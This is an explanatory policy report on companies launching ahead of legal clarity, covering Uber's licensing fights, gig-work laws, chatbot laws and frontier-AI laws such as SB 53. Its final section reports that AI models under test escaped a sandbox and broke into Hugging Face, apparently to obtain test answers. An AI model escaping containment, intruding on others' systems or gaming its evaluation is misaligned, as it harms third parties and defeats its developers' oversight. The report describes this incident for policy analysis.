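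The short licence let TfL review Uber again early, and it found serious problems. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people had put their photographs on other drivers' Uber accounts and carried passengers on 14,788 trips. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) reports that all these trips were uninsured and that some of the drivers had no licence. TfL granted a two-month licence in September 2019 while it sought more information, then refused a longer one on November 25. Uber could still operate until its appeals ended.

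Uber won again on September 28, 2020. The judge at Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) found that Uber had mishandled the photo fraud but had not tried to conceal it. Uber's first software fix had failed, and one of its audits had missed 13 of the drivers involved. It had since improved its document checks and testing of software changes, and two consulting firms had confirmed that it had closed the gaps. The judge granted an 18-month licence with agreed conditions and ordered Uber to pay £374,770 towards TfL's costs.

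TfL had some success in changing how Uber ran its business. Regulatory breaches fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. The chair of Uber's London board conceded that a review TfL commissioned had sped up some improvements.

The second refusal achieved less than the fall in breaches suggests, though. Uber had begun its programme to eliminate breaches in February 2019, nine months before that refusal. TfL also found inaccurate and inconsistent data in Uber's compliance reports. The last quarter coincided with Britain's first pandemic lockdown, when far fewer people were travelling. Francis Taylor Building, the chambers of the taxi trade's lawyers, emphasised that Uber had seriously compromised passenger safety while operating under the licence meant to test its reforms.

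TfL later gave Uber more time between reviews. It granted Uber a 30-month licence in March 2022 (Engadget, *Uber secures 30-month London taxi license*, 2022) and another in 2024, which lasts until March 2027 (TaxiPoint, *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027*, 2024).

In these cases, whether a service stopped depended more on how soon the regulator's decision took effect than on whether the company needed a licence from that regulator. Cruise in California and Uber in London both needed one, but only the California DMV's decision took effect before an appeal, and only Cruise had to stop. Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT withdrawn within days, although OpenAI needed no licence from it. Control over Uber's licence still let TfL demand reports, new directors and notice of changes over several years.

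Immediate orders work less well against a company that is willing to leave, as DeepSeek was in Italy. They are also risky when it is unclear whether a regulation applies, because a court may never decide the question, as happened with Uber in San Francisco. London's slower procedure tested the evidence on both sides, but passengers remained exposed to any failings that Uber had not yet fixed.

### Fines and the threat of prison in France

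France responded to UberPop first with a fine and finally with arrests. UberPop was an app service that connected passengers with private car owners who had no taxi licence. Uber France ran it from February 2014 to July 2015, according to the Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest civil court.

On October 16, 2014, a Paris criminal court fined Uber €100,000 for giving the impression that UberPop was legal, and ordered it to publish a notice of the conviction on its websites (Lexing, 2016). An appeals court later raised the fine to €150,000. A new French law banned the service in January 2015, but Uber kept running it for several more months, according to NDTV's *Uber Fined 150,000 Euros for Misleading Practices in France*. Uber challenged the law in France and complained to the European Commission. Fortune (2015) reported that Uber executives had said they would continue until a court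 ruled against the service.

In late June 2015 a French taxi strike turned violent, with cars set on fire and reports of attacks on UberPop passengers. The interior minister ordered another ban. On Monday, June 29, police arrested Thibaud Simphal, who ran Uber in France, and Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, its head for western Europe. Uber suspended UberPop that Friday. Simphal said the main reason was to protect drivers, according to the BBC's *Uber suspends UberPOP in France* (2015).

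The timing makes personal liability a plausible explanation. Uber had continued for more than eight months after the first fine and about six months after the January ban, but stopped four days after the arrests. The two executives faced up to five years in prison. But the violence and the minister's order came in the same two weeks, and either could have persuaded Uber to stop, so the cause can't be determined from this episode alone.

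The court's sentences were much lighter than the maximum. In June 2016 it fined Uber €800,000, Gore-Coty €30,000 and Simphal €20,000, and suspended half of each fine. Fortune's *French Court Slaps Uber and Its Executives With Fines* (2016) reports that it also refused the prosecutor's request to ban the two men from running a company. The fines cannot have caused the withdrawal, which happened eleven months earlier, although the prospect of them might have contributed.

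Excluding the suspended half, Uber's two criminal fines came to €550,000, or about €32,000 for each month that UberPop operated. The service claimed 500,000 users, according to The Local, so the fines amounted to about one euro per user. Uber could easily have regarded them as affordable. Taxi companies had sought €100 million in damages, Courthouse News reported.

Uber also argued that the French law was invalid because France had not notified the European Commission before adopting it. The EU's highest court rejected that argument in April 2018, according to WGBH's *France Can Bring Criminal Charges Against Uber, Judges Rule* (2018). UberPop had stopped operating in France almost three years earlier, so the ruling mattered mainly for the prosecution and for future services.

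Lawsuits by competitors can make launching first more expensive, but the French awards to individual drivers were small. In one case, reported in The Jordan Times' *Uber ordered to pay taxi drivers damages in France*, a court awarded 910 taxi drivers €192 each and their federation €5,000. The court found that UberPop had harmed the image of licensed drivers by passing off untrained drivers as professionals.

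In a separate case brought by almost 150 taxi drivers, the Paris appeals court based damages on what UberPop had gained. Its October 2023 ruling considered how much an UberPop driver saved by ignoring the rules and adjusted the sum to reflect the two sides' volumes of business. The Cour de cassation partly overturned the award in April 2025. According to Vogel & Vogel's *Concurrence déloyale* (2025), taxi drivers who cannot prove an economic loss may recover only for moral harm, which includes damage to their image. But according to a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the company must prove that its competitors lost nothing. Who bears the burden of proof could decide many cases, because either side would struggle to reconstruct the fares a driver would have earned.

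Even the more generous method is a limited deterrent. The Cour de cassation explained in 2024 that such damages compensate the victim rather than punish the offender, and cannot exceed the offender's unfair advantage. A company that pays back all its gains is no worse off than if it had obeyed the law, so if there is some chance that nobody will sue, breaking the law is still profitable on average.

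The other cases do not fairly test whether a large fine works, because regulators could not collect from Clearview and California fined Uber only a tiny amount. The cases do show that regulators can change a company's behaviour without a large fine.

Personal liability works only if the authorities can reach the people responsible. French police could arrest Simphal and Gore-Coty because both men were in Paris.

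### Popularity with users

Uber tested its popularity most openly in London, where it launched a petition on the day of TfL's first refusal. Uber told supporters that the refusal would put more than 40,000 licensed drivers out of work. The petition gained nearly 70,000 signatures by mid-afternoon and eventually attracted 856,146 supporters. Fortune (2017) reported that the petition's listed author changed on the afternoon of the launch from the general manager of Uber's London business to "Uber London".

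TfL did not reverse its decision. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, who chaired TfL, replied the next day that TfL had decided independently, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017). Uber soon became more conciliatory, and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, apologised in an open letter and met TfL's commissioner, as Fortune's *A Timeline to Uber's Recent Troubles in London* (2017) recounts. When the magistrate granted a licence nine months later, she relied on Uber's new governance and the agreed conditions. TfL refused Uber a licence again in 2019, despite the company's millions of customers.

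Popularity also failed to save UberPop, and Italy's order against ChatGPT took effect even though the chatbot was already famous. Both cases are evidence against the claim that a company can grow too big to ban. Uber did keep operating in London throughout. The appeal rules are enough to explain that, but Uber's popularity may also have made officials more willing to negotiate conditions.

Kang expects a company's popularity to influence mainly elected lawmakers, which fits Uber and Lyft's success with the Texas legislature after their defeat in Austin. A popular company may therefore have more success changing a rule than resisting an order under the existing one. Kang relies on selected examples, which do not establish how often popularity succeeds.

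Private lawsuits may avoid political pressure, but they can fail for other reasons. Kang notes that American courts largely dismissed taxi companies' attempts to force regulation of Uber and Lyft. London cab drivers and former minicab businesses brought claims worth an estimated £340 million over Uber's allegedly unlawful operations, but a High Court judge ruled that they had waited too long to sue, according to Law360's *Uber Defeats £340M Claim From UK Cab Drivers*.

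### Stopping in one place and continuing in another

Most regulators could stop a service only within their own territory, and several companies in the table did much the same thing elsewhere. UberPop is a less clear case of repetition because Uber was running it in several European countries at once. By June 2016, courts in Italy, Spain and Germany had also declared it illegal.

Uber's response in France was more lasting. It focused on its existing service with professional drivers, who numbered about 10,000 there by 2016, and later said it had used no unlicensed drivers in France since 2015. Because Uber already had this service, complying cost it much less than closing the whole business would have. Zoox's exemption similarly let it keep most of its fleet running, but xAI had no equally easy option while it waited for its permitted turbines.

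## How the disputes changed the rules that followed

Many of these disputes reached lawmakers, who, unlike courts, can change the legal definitions at issue. California created a separate legal category for ride-hailing companies, and Texas passed a law that overrode a city's rules that the companies opposed. But California and the EU also adopted employment rules that made it harder for the companies to treat drivers as independent contractors. Lawmakers have more often extended rules to cover chatbot developers, though some state bills contain exemptions that suit the largest companies.

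### A new category for ride-hailing

In September 2013, the California Public Utilities Commission created a new regulatory category, the transportation network company, just after rejecting Uber's claim that it was not a carrier. The commission announced that Lyft, SideCar and UberX were charter-party carriers (CPUC, 2013). It could therefore have held them to the existing rules for such carriers, but it wrote new ones, in a decision whose title mentions both public safety and "allowing new entrants to the transportation industry". The vote was unanimous, and California was the first state to adopt such rules, according to The Next Web's *California becomes first state to regulate ride-sharing services* (2013).

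The new companies competed mainly with taxis, which California leaves to its cities. San Francisco's taxi rules were stricter on most commercial points.

| | San Francisco taxis | Transportation network companies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The city | The state commission |
| Number of cars | Capped | No cap |
| Fares | Set by the city | Set by the company |
| Street hails | Allowed | Prohibited |
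| Check of drivers' criminal records | Fingerprints | Name and identity number |
| Car | A licensed taxi | The driver's own |

The state's requirements for ride-hailing companies included record checks, training, insurance and zero tolerance for drugs and alcohol, according to socalTECH's *California Public Utilities Commissions Approves Rules For Lyft, SideCar, Uber* (2013). These rules concerned safety. Only taxis had to obey the cap on cars and the fixed fares, which determined how fast a company could grow.

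Hansu Kim, president of San Francisco's DeSoto Cab, called ride-sharing "a commercial business that venture capital is backing" and said the rules for commercial vehicles should apply to it, according to Associated Press' *California adopts car-sharing service regulations* (2013). Commissioner Michel Florio thought California's decision was fair because some people relied on taxis and others used only the apps. Los Angeles and other cities continued trying to keep the services out.

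The new category also had a gap. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver in San Francisco struck and killed Sofia Liu, who was six. He was waiting for a ride request, and Uber said its insurance did not cover drivers between trips. In 2014 the legislature passed AB 2293, one of several later laws that CPUC lists, which required coverage from the moment a driver switches on the app. The companies kept the favourable category but had to accept a stricter rule about when their responsibility begins.

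### How Texas overrode Austin

Austin's city council wrote its December 2015 ordinance for ride-hailing companies, requiring their drivers to pass fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft sought looser rules rather than arguing that the ordinance didn't cover them. They collected enough signatures to put their proposal to a public vote and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. They lost in May 2016 and suspended service in the city two days later.

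Smaller services, including a local nonprofit called RideAustin, entered the market and fingerprinted their drivers. This is evidence that ride-hailing was possible under the rule, although these services did not have to apply it across hundreds of cities, as Uber would have.

Uber and Lyft took the dispute to the Texas legislature. On May 29, 2017, Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that moved the regulation of ride-hailing from cities to the state. It requires a state permit and a criminal record check, but no fingerprinting. Both companies returned to Austin at once, after a little over a year away. By early 2018, about forty states had overridden local ride-hailing rules at least in part.

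Leaving Austin cost the companies one city's revenue, but they still earned money everywhere else and could wait for the legislature to act. A taxi firm with all its cars in Austin did not have that option. Pollman and Barry expected companies to do better against local rules, but in Texas the companies' expensive local campaign failed and they won in the state legislature.

### Who counts as an employee

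California's legislature moved against the companies on employment. In September 2019 it passed Assembly Bill 5, which wrote into statute a test that the state's supreme court had adopted the year before. The test presumes that a worker is an employee. A company that wants to treat her as a contractor must prove three things:

- It does not control how she does the work.
- The work is outside the usual course of its business.
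- She has an established, independent trade of the same kind.

The second condition seemed impossible for a company that sells rides to meet. Uber's chief lawyer, Tony West, nevertheless said that driving was outside Uber's usual business, which he described as running a technology platform. Uber had described itself to California's regulator in much the same way in 2010. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge rejected this argument and ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both companies threatened to suspend service in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold.

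Meanwhile Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies had put their own definition on the ballot. They spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, roughly ten times what their opponents spent, and in November 2020 almost 59 percent of voters approved it. The measure makes an app-based driver a contractor if the company does not set her hours, does not require her to accept particular trips and lets her work for competitors.

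In *Aslam*, the UK Supreme Court held that similar freedoms did not stop a driver from being a worker while she was working. Under California's Proposition 22, those freedoms determine a driver's status. The measure also guarantees drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and completing it. California's supreme court upheld the measure in 2024, and the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it.

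The vote is ambiguous evidence of what Californians thought about employment law. The measure gave drivers some benefits they had lacked, and many voters may have wanted to keep a service they used, which the companies had warned would become scarce and expensive if the measure failed. Even so, Proposition 22 shows that a well-funded company can lose in the legislature and in court and then get voters to pass the rule it wants.

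The Council, where the EU's national governments cast the final vote, adopted the Platform Work Directive on October 14, 2024, after almost three years of negotiation. No government voted against it and only Germany abstained, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), from the personal blog Thoughts of European. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes employment and the platform has to prove otherwise. This puts the reasoning of cases such as *Aslam* into legislation and spares the worker much of the burden of proof.

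The directive also regulates the software used to manage workers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that platforms must tell workers how automated systems are used to evaluate them, and that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. They cite European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms and that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status.

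A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law before most of its rules apply to companies. Only four of the 27 member states met the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), published by the Hungarian news site 444, reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published a timetable, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

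Like slow enforcement, the delay lets a platform keep treating its drivers as contractors until the national law changes or a court rules against it. The EU's top court can fine a late government, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive protecting whistle-blowers. But taxpayers pay that fine, not the platforms.

National drafting also reopens the definition of an employee. On deadline day, the Commission said the directive helps decide who is an employee "under national rules", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Each country therefore decides which facts count as control, and companies can lobby 27 governments over that decision. Stawiska reports that unions fear some governments will use the opportunity to weaken existing protections.

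Workers have also won cases under existing law while waiting for new rules. In 2020 Spain's supreme court held that riders for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

### Driverless cars and trucks in California

California has tightened its vehicle rules while opening the roads to more vehicles. In April 2018, two weeks after the crash in Tempe, the state began letting companies apply for permits to test cars with nobody inside. That change greatly benefited companies such as Waymo that had accepted the permit system from the start.

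Driverless cars also exposed a gap in traffic law, because police give tickets to drivers. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo after what looked like an illegal U-turn and found nobody to cite. California's legislature had already passed a law to fix this, which took effect in July 2026. It lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV.

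The new law settles who the regulated party is before a company can dispute it. A notice also differs from a ticket because any single violation matters less to the company than the DMV's power over its permit. This approach depends on the company having a permit. A person using Tesla's supervised software is still the driver, so the officer tickets her.

Trucks had to wait longer because California banned tests of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds until April 28, 2026, when the DMV changed its rules. In August the agency gave the first permits to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI, which the ban had kept off their home state's roads for years. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that each truck must have a safety driver behind the wheel and stay off roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless it is taking a direct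 route between destinations.

The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, asked a court in Alameda County on August 5 to strike down the truck rules. It argues that the DMV failed to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. If the union wins, Aurora and Kodiak could lose permits they waited years to get, even though neither did anything wrong.

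### Extending the law to more chatbots

In February 2026, Ofcom said that it could not investigate xAI over illegal images made in the standalone Grok app. The British government responded later that month by announcing that it would make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. It also asked Parliament for a power to amend the Act to cover AI-generated material, which would remove the distinction between images that users share on X and images they make in private. However, the power will not affect companies until ministers use it, and their amendments will determine which chatbots the Act covers.

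New York put its definition in the statute itself. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars chatbot operators from offering twelve categories of unsafe features, including sexual content, claims to have human emotions and encouragement of self-harm, to anyone who is under 18 or whose age the operator has not checked. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, and a court could shut the chatbot down or order the company to destroy data, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

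The definition is much wider than the title's "AI companions" and fits ChatGPT as well as it fits a simulated friend. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes it as covering generative AI with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs".

New York's law exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, for technical help, research and efficiency, or for a business's internal use. According to Bot Mutiny, a chatbot offered to the public qualifies only if it cannot discuss anything beyond its exempt purpose. A general-purpose assistant's wide range of uses therefore brings it within the law, although OpenAI has cited ChatGPT's generality to argue that professional licensing law does not apply to it.

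Two other familiar arguments will be harder to make. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, notes that the duty falls on whoever provides the chatbot to the user, so a company that puts its brand on another developer's model cannot simply refer the attorney general to that developer. The law also covers conduct occurring even partly in New York, but not use by someone physically outside the state.

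Such a broad definition can cause problems. The law restricts the use of health information that a user disclosed in an earlier session. Brinsa, a consultant, repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar the next. The chatbot might not be allowed to warn her based on what she said the day before. The definition of an unsafe feature also refers to behaviour "at any point" in a conversation, so a single strange answer might violate the law.

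Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools and that its vagueness raises First Amendment problems. New York has left developers little room to argue that the law does not cover them, so they will probably argue that they did not break it or that it is unconstitutional. No court appeared to have considered the law by early December 2026.

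California chose a different method for its chatbot law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. It generally asks operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. That gives a careful company a better defence if its chatbot produces one bad answer, but leaves more room to dispute what is reasonable.

### Who wrote the definitions

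The people who draft a scope provision often have a stake in whom it covers. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced New York's bill after working on it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group (New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*). The attorney general therefore helped write a law that she will enforce, and she can add to the list of unsafe features by regulation. An enforcer has reason to prefer a definition that leaves little to dispute. The first version regulated any "advanced chatbot", a term lawmakers later replaced with "covered AI companion".

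Less is known about how several other state bills were drafted. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills introduced in early 2026 in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but all except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots built into another service. Under such an exemption, a developer might have to prevent a chatbot from encouraging suicide in a standalone app, but not when the same chatbot appears inside a social network or another web application. Transformer pointed out that companies such as Google and Meta could benefit.

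Some of the bills also limited who could sue and when a company had to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Arizona's protections for children covered only minors with an account, so they would not cover a 12-year-old who used a free chatbot without registering.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on March 18. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

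The shared wording is good evidence that the bills had a common source, and Google's support and suggested edits show that it was involved in at least one of them. This evidence does not establish that Google wrote the exemption, since states often copy each other's bills and the technology industry was divided. On the day of the Hawaii hearing, the trade group NetChoice (2026) opposed the bill that Google supported, citing "sweeping data privacy mandates" and vague standards.

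Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law with disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards for minors and a set response to questions about self-harm. A company can sincerely support duties like these and still gain a great deal from a definition that exempts some of its products.

Colorado's bill became law on May 29, 2026, and takes effect on the same day as New York's. Exemptions remained important enough that Fox and Shah (2026) titled their analysis *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*. Idaho and Nebraska have also enacted chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Gluck and Fryc (2026), who track legislation for the Future of Privacy Forum, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, so many more definitions are still open to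 influence.

### Whether launching first wins favourable law

Companies that launched before the legal question was settled have had mixed results from lawmakers and regulators.

| What companies launched | What followed | Effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| UberX and Lyft in California | A new carrier category, 2013 | Mostly favourable |
| Ride-hailing in Austin | A state law overriding the city, 2017 | Favourable |
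| UberPop in France | A national ban, 2015 | Stricter |
| Rides by contractors in California | Assembly Bill 5, then Proposition 22 | Stricter, then favourable |
| Rides by contractors in the EU | The Platform Work Directive, 2024 | Stricter |
| Uber's supervised self-driving cars in California | A definition that expressly includes supervised driving | Stricter |
| Whoop's blood pressure feature | Looser FDA guidance, 2026 | Favourable |
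| General-purpose chatbots in New York | The law of October 2026 | Stricter |

NHTSA's proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement would also favour companies that had already built cars without the pedal. The EPA's turbine rule went against xAI's reading, though it relaxed other limits. The list contains well-known disputes, so it cannot show how often the strategy works.

The favourable results also do not prove that launching first produced them, since waiting can lead to a favourable law too. Aurora and Kodiak obeyed California's truck ban and eventually got the rule they wanted, and Waymo held a permit while the state wrote its rules for driverless cars. But waiting took the truck companies years, and Uber would have found it harder to win a new regulatory category in 2013 if few Californians had used its app.

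The ride-hailing companies did best when they could take the question to a different decision-maker, such as the Texas legislature or California's voters. Millions of people also used and liked their product. Chatbots are at least as popular, but popularity alone did not protect their developers from stricter laws. Those laws tended to follow when the people harmed were easy to identify and had organised support. Drivers had unions, and the families who pushed for New York's law included the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide they blame on ChatGPT.

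A company may still benefit from launching first even if a stricter law follows, because the law can take years to arrive. Uber had operated in California for nine years before the legislature passed Assembly Bill 5, and New York's law will take effect just over four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both companies gained customers and money in those years, and they could use the money to influence the next legal definition.

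## What the record implies for oversight of frontier models

New York's chatbot law covers products based on how they converse. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, apply mainly based on how much computation went into training and how much the developer earns. Those tests leave less room to argue over definitions, but often only the developer knows the figures, and in California it also writes some of the rules that bind it.

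### Thresholds for computation and revenue

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

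Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed on March 27, 2026, brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they replaced a computation test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

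The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. Its rules for general-purpose models start at roughly 10²³ training operations. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so its developer has extra safety duties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
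| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |

According to EUbusiness, the European Commission could enforce the EU rules only from August 2, 2026. EUbusiness also reports that models already on the market by August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

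The laws also differ on models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The EU's duties apply to companies that place a model on the market, so they may not cover a model that a developer keeps entirely to itself.

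SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could try to apply that exclusion to a wide preview by calling it an evaluation, much as xAI called its turbines temporary.

### A model near the threshold

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 700 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb for models that use every parameter on every token is six operations per parameter per token:

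6 × (7 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is 16 percent below California's threshold. The start-up then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations to improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SB 53 counts this later training, so the total is 1.04 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the model. If the start-up had estimated the second stage at 1.6 × 10²⁵, the total would be exactly 10²⁶, and the law would not apply because it requires *more* than that. A 20 percent disagreement about one stage of training would therefore determine whether the law applies. Outsiders could not easily check the estimate, because the public report does not have to include it.

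If a second company does the reinforcement learning, the total computation used to train the finished model is still above 10²⁶ operations. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computation to train it, and each company could say that it used less. California could argue that the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, so the second company inherits the first one's total. The wording supports both readings. Under the companies' reading, neither of them would be a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model.

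The EU rules avoid this gap in the example. The first company's model is already more than eight times over the systemic-risk threshold before anyone modifies it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the second company would become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original computation, which is 2.8 × 10²⁵ here, and it stays below that amount. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this test applies only to other companies, because the original developer's later changes count as part of the same model.

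Computation is an imperfect measure of responsibility, though. In the Uber and Workday cases, courts asked who controlled the activity. A company can sometimes remove a model's safeguards with extra training that uses far less than one-third of the original computation.

SB 53's requirements also depend on a developer's revenue. If the start-up does all the training itself but earned only $300 million last year, SB 53 does not require it to have a safety framework. The law's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with billions in investment but few sales could train a very powerful model and face almost no penalty.

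### Contesting coverage in the EU

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the model remains covered unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons.

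The Commission has considerable discretion over these arguments. Its guidelines compare a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, describes this standard as deliberately broad because it is expected to evolve. A provider might therefore lose the argument this year but win it in two years with the same model, once more capable models exist.

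This procedure reverses much of what happens under self-certification. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its reasons after the Cybercab was on the road, whereas an AI provider in the EU has to give its reasons first, prove its case and follow the rules in the meantime. In the decision model, a weak argument therefore gives the provider no extra months free of the duties.

The EU procedure still begins with the provider's own count of its computation. A company that puts its total at 9 × 10²⁴ does not notify the Commission, which may then not know there is anything to check. A provider can also sell its model without prior approval while the Commission considers the arguments.

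California's law is closer to self-certification. A developer decides whether it is covered, and no official has to agree before the developer releases a model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Requiring developers to report confidentially how much computation they use would help with verification.

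### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards

The first public dispute under SB 53 was over a rule that OpenAI had written. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan that SB 53 required it to follow. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

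OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had explained its reading in a safety report published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, but also that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect ones.

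OpenAI accepted that SB 53 applied to the company but disputed whether one requirement in its own framework applied to one model, which is a smaller coverage dispute. Ambiguous wording is a weaker excuse for OpenAI than it was for General Electric, which had to interpret rules written by the EPA. OpenAI could have rewritten the passage before the launch, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

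In OpenAI's favour, it published its interpretation with the model, and a requirement that applies only to highly autonomous models is sensible. The allegation is hard to resolve without deciding who bears the risk when a test is inconclusive, and if OpenAI does, it should have added the safeguards.

In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no official finding on the allegation by early December 2026. In July, critics raised a similar question about a model OpenAI was using internally. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards before development can continue.

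Making these frameworks binding also gives developers a reason to write vaguer ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This does not show that SB 53 caused the changes.

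### An attack that SB 53 did not clearly cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking turned off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting the sandbox to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

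According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California because SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations. But the law also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion applies only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not escape. California could have argued that OpenAI had to report the incident, but it would have had to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

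In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

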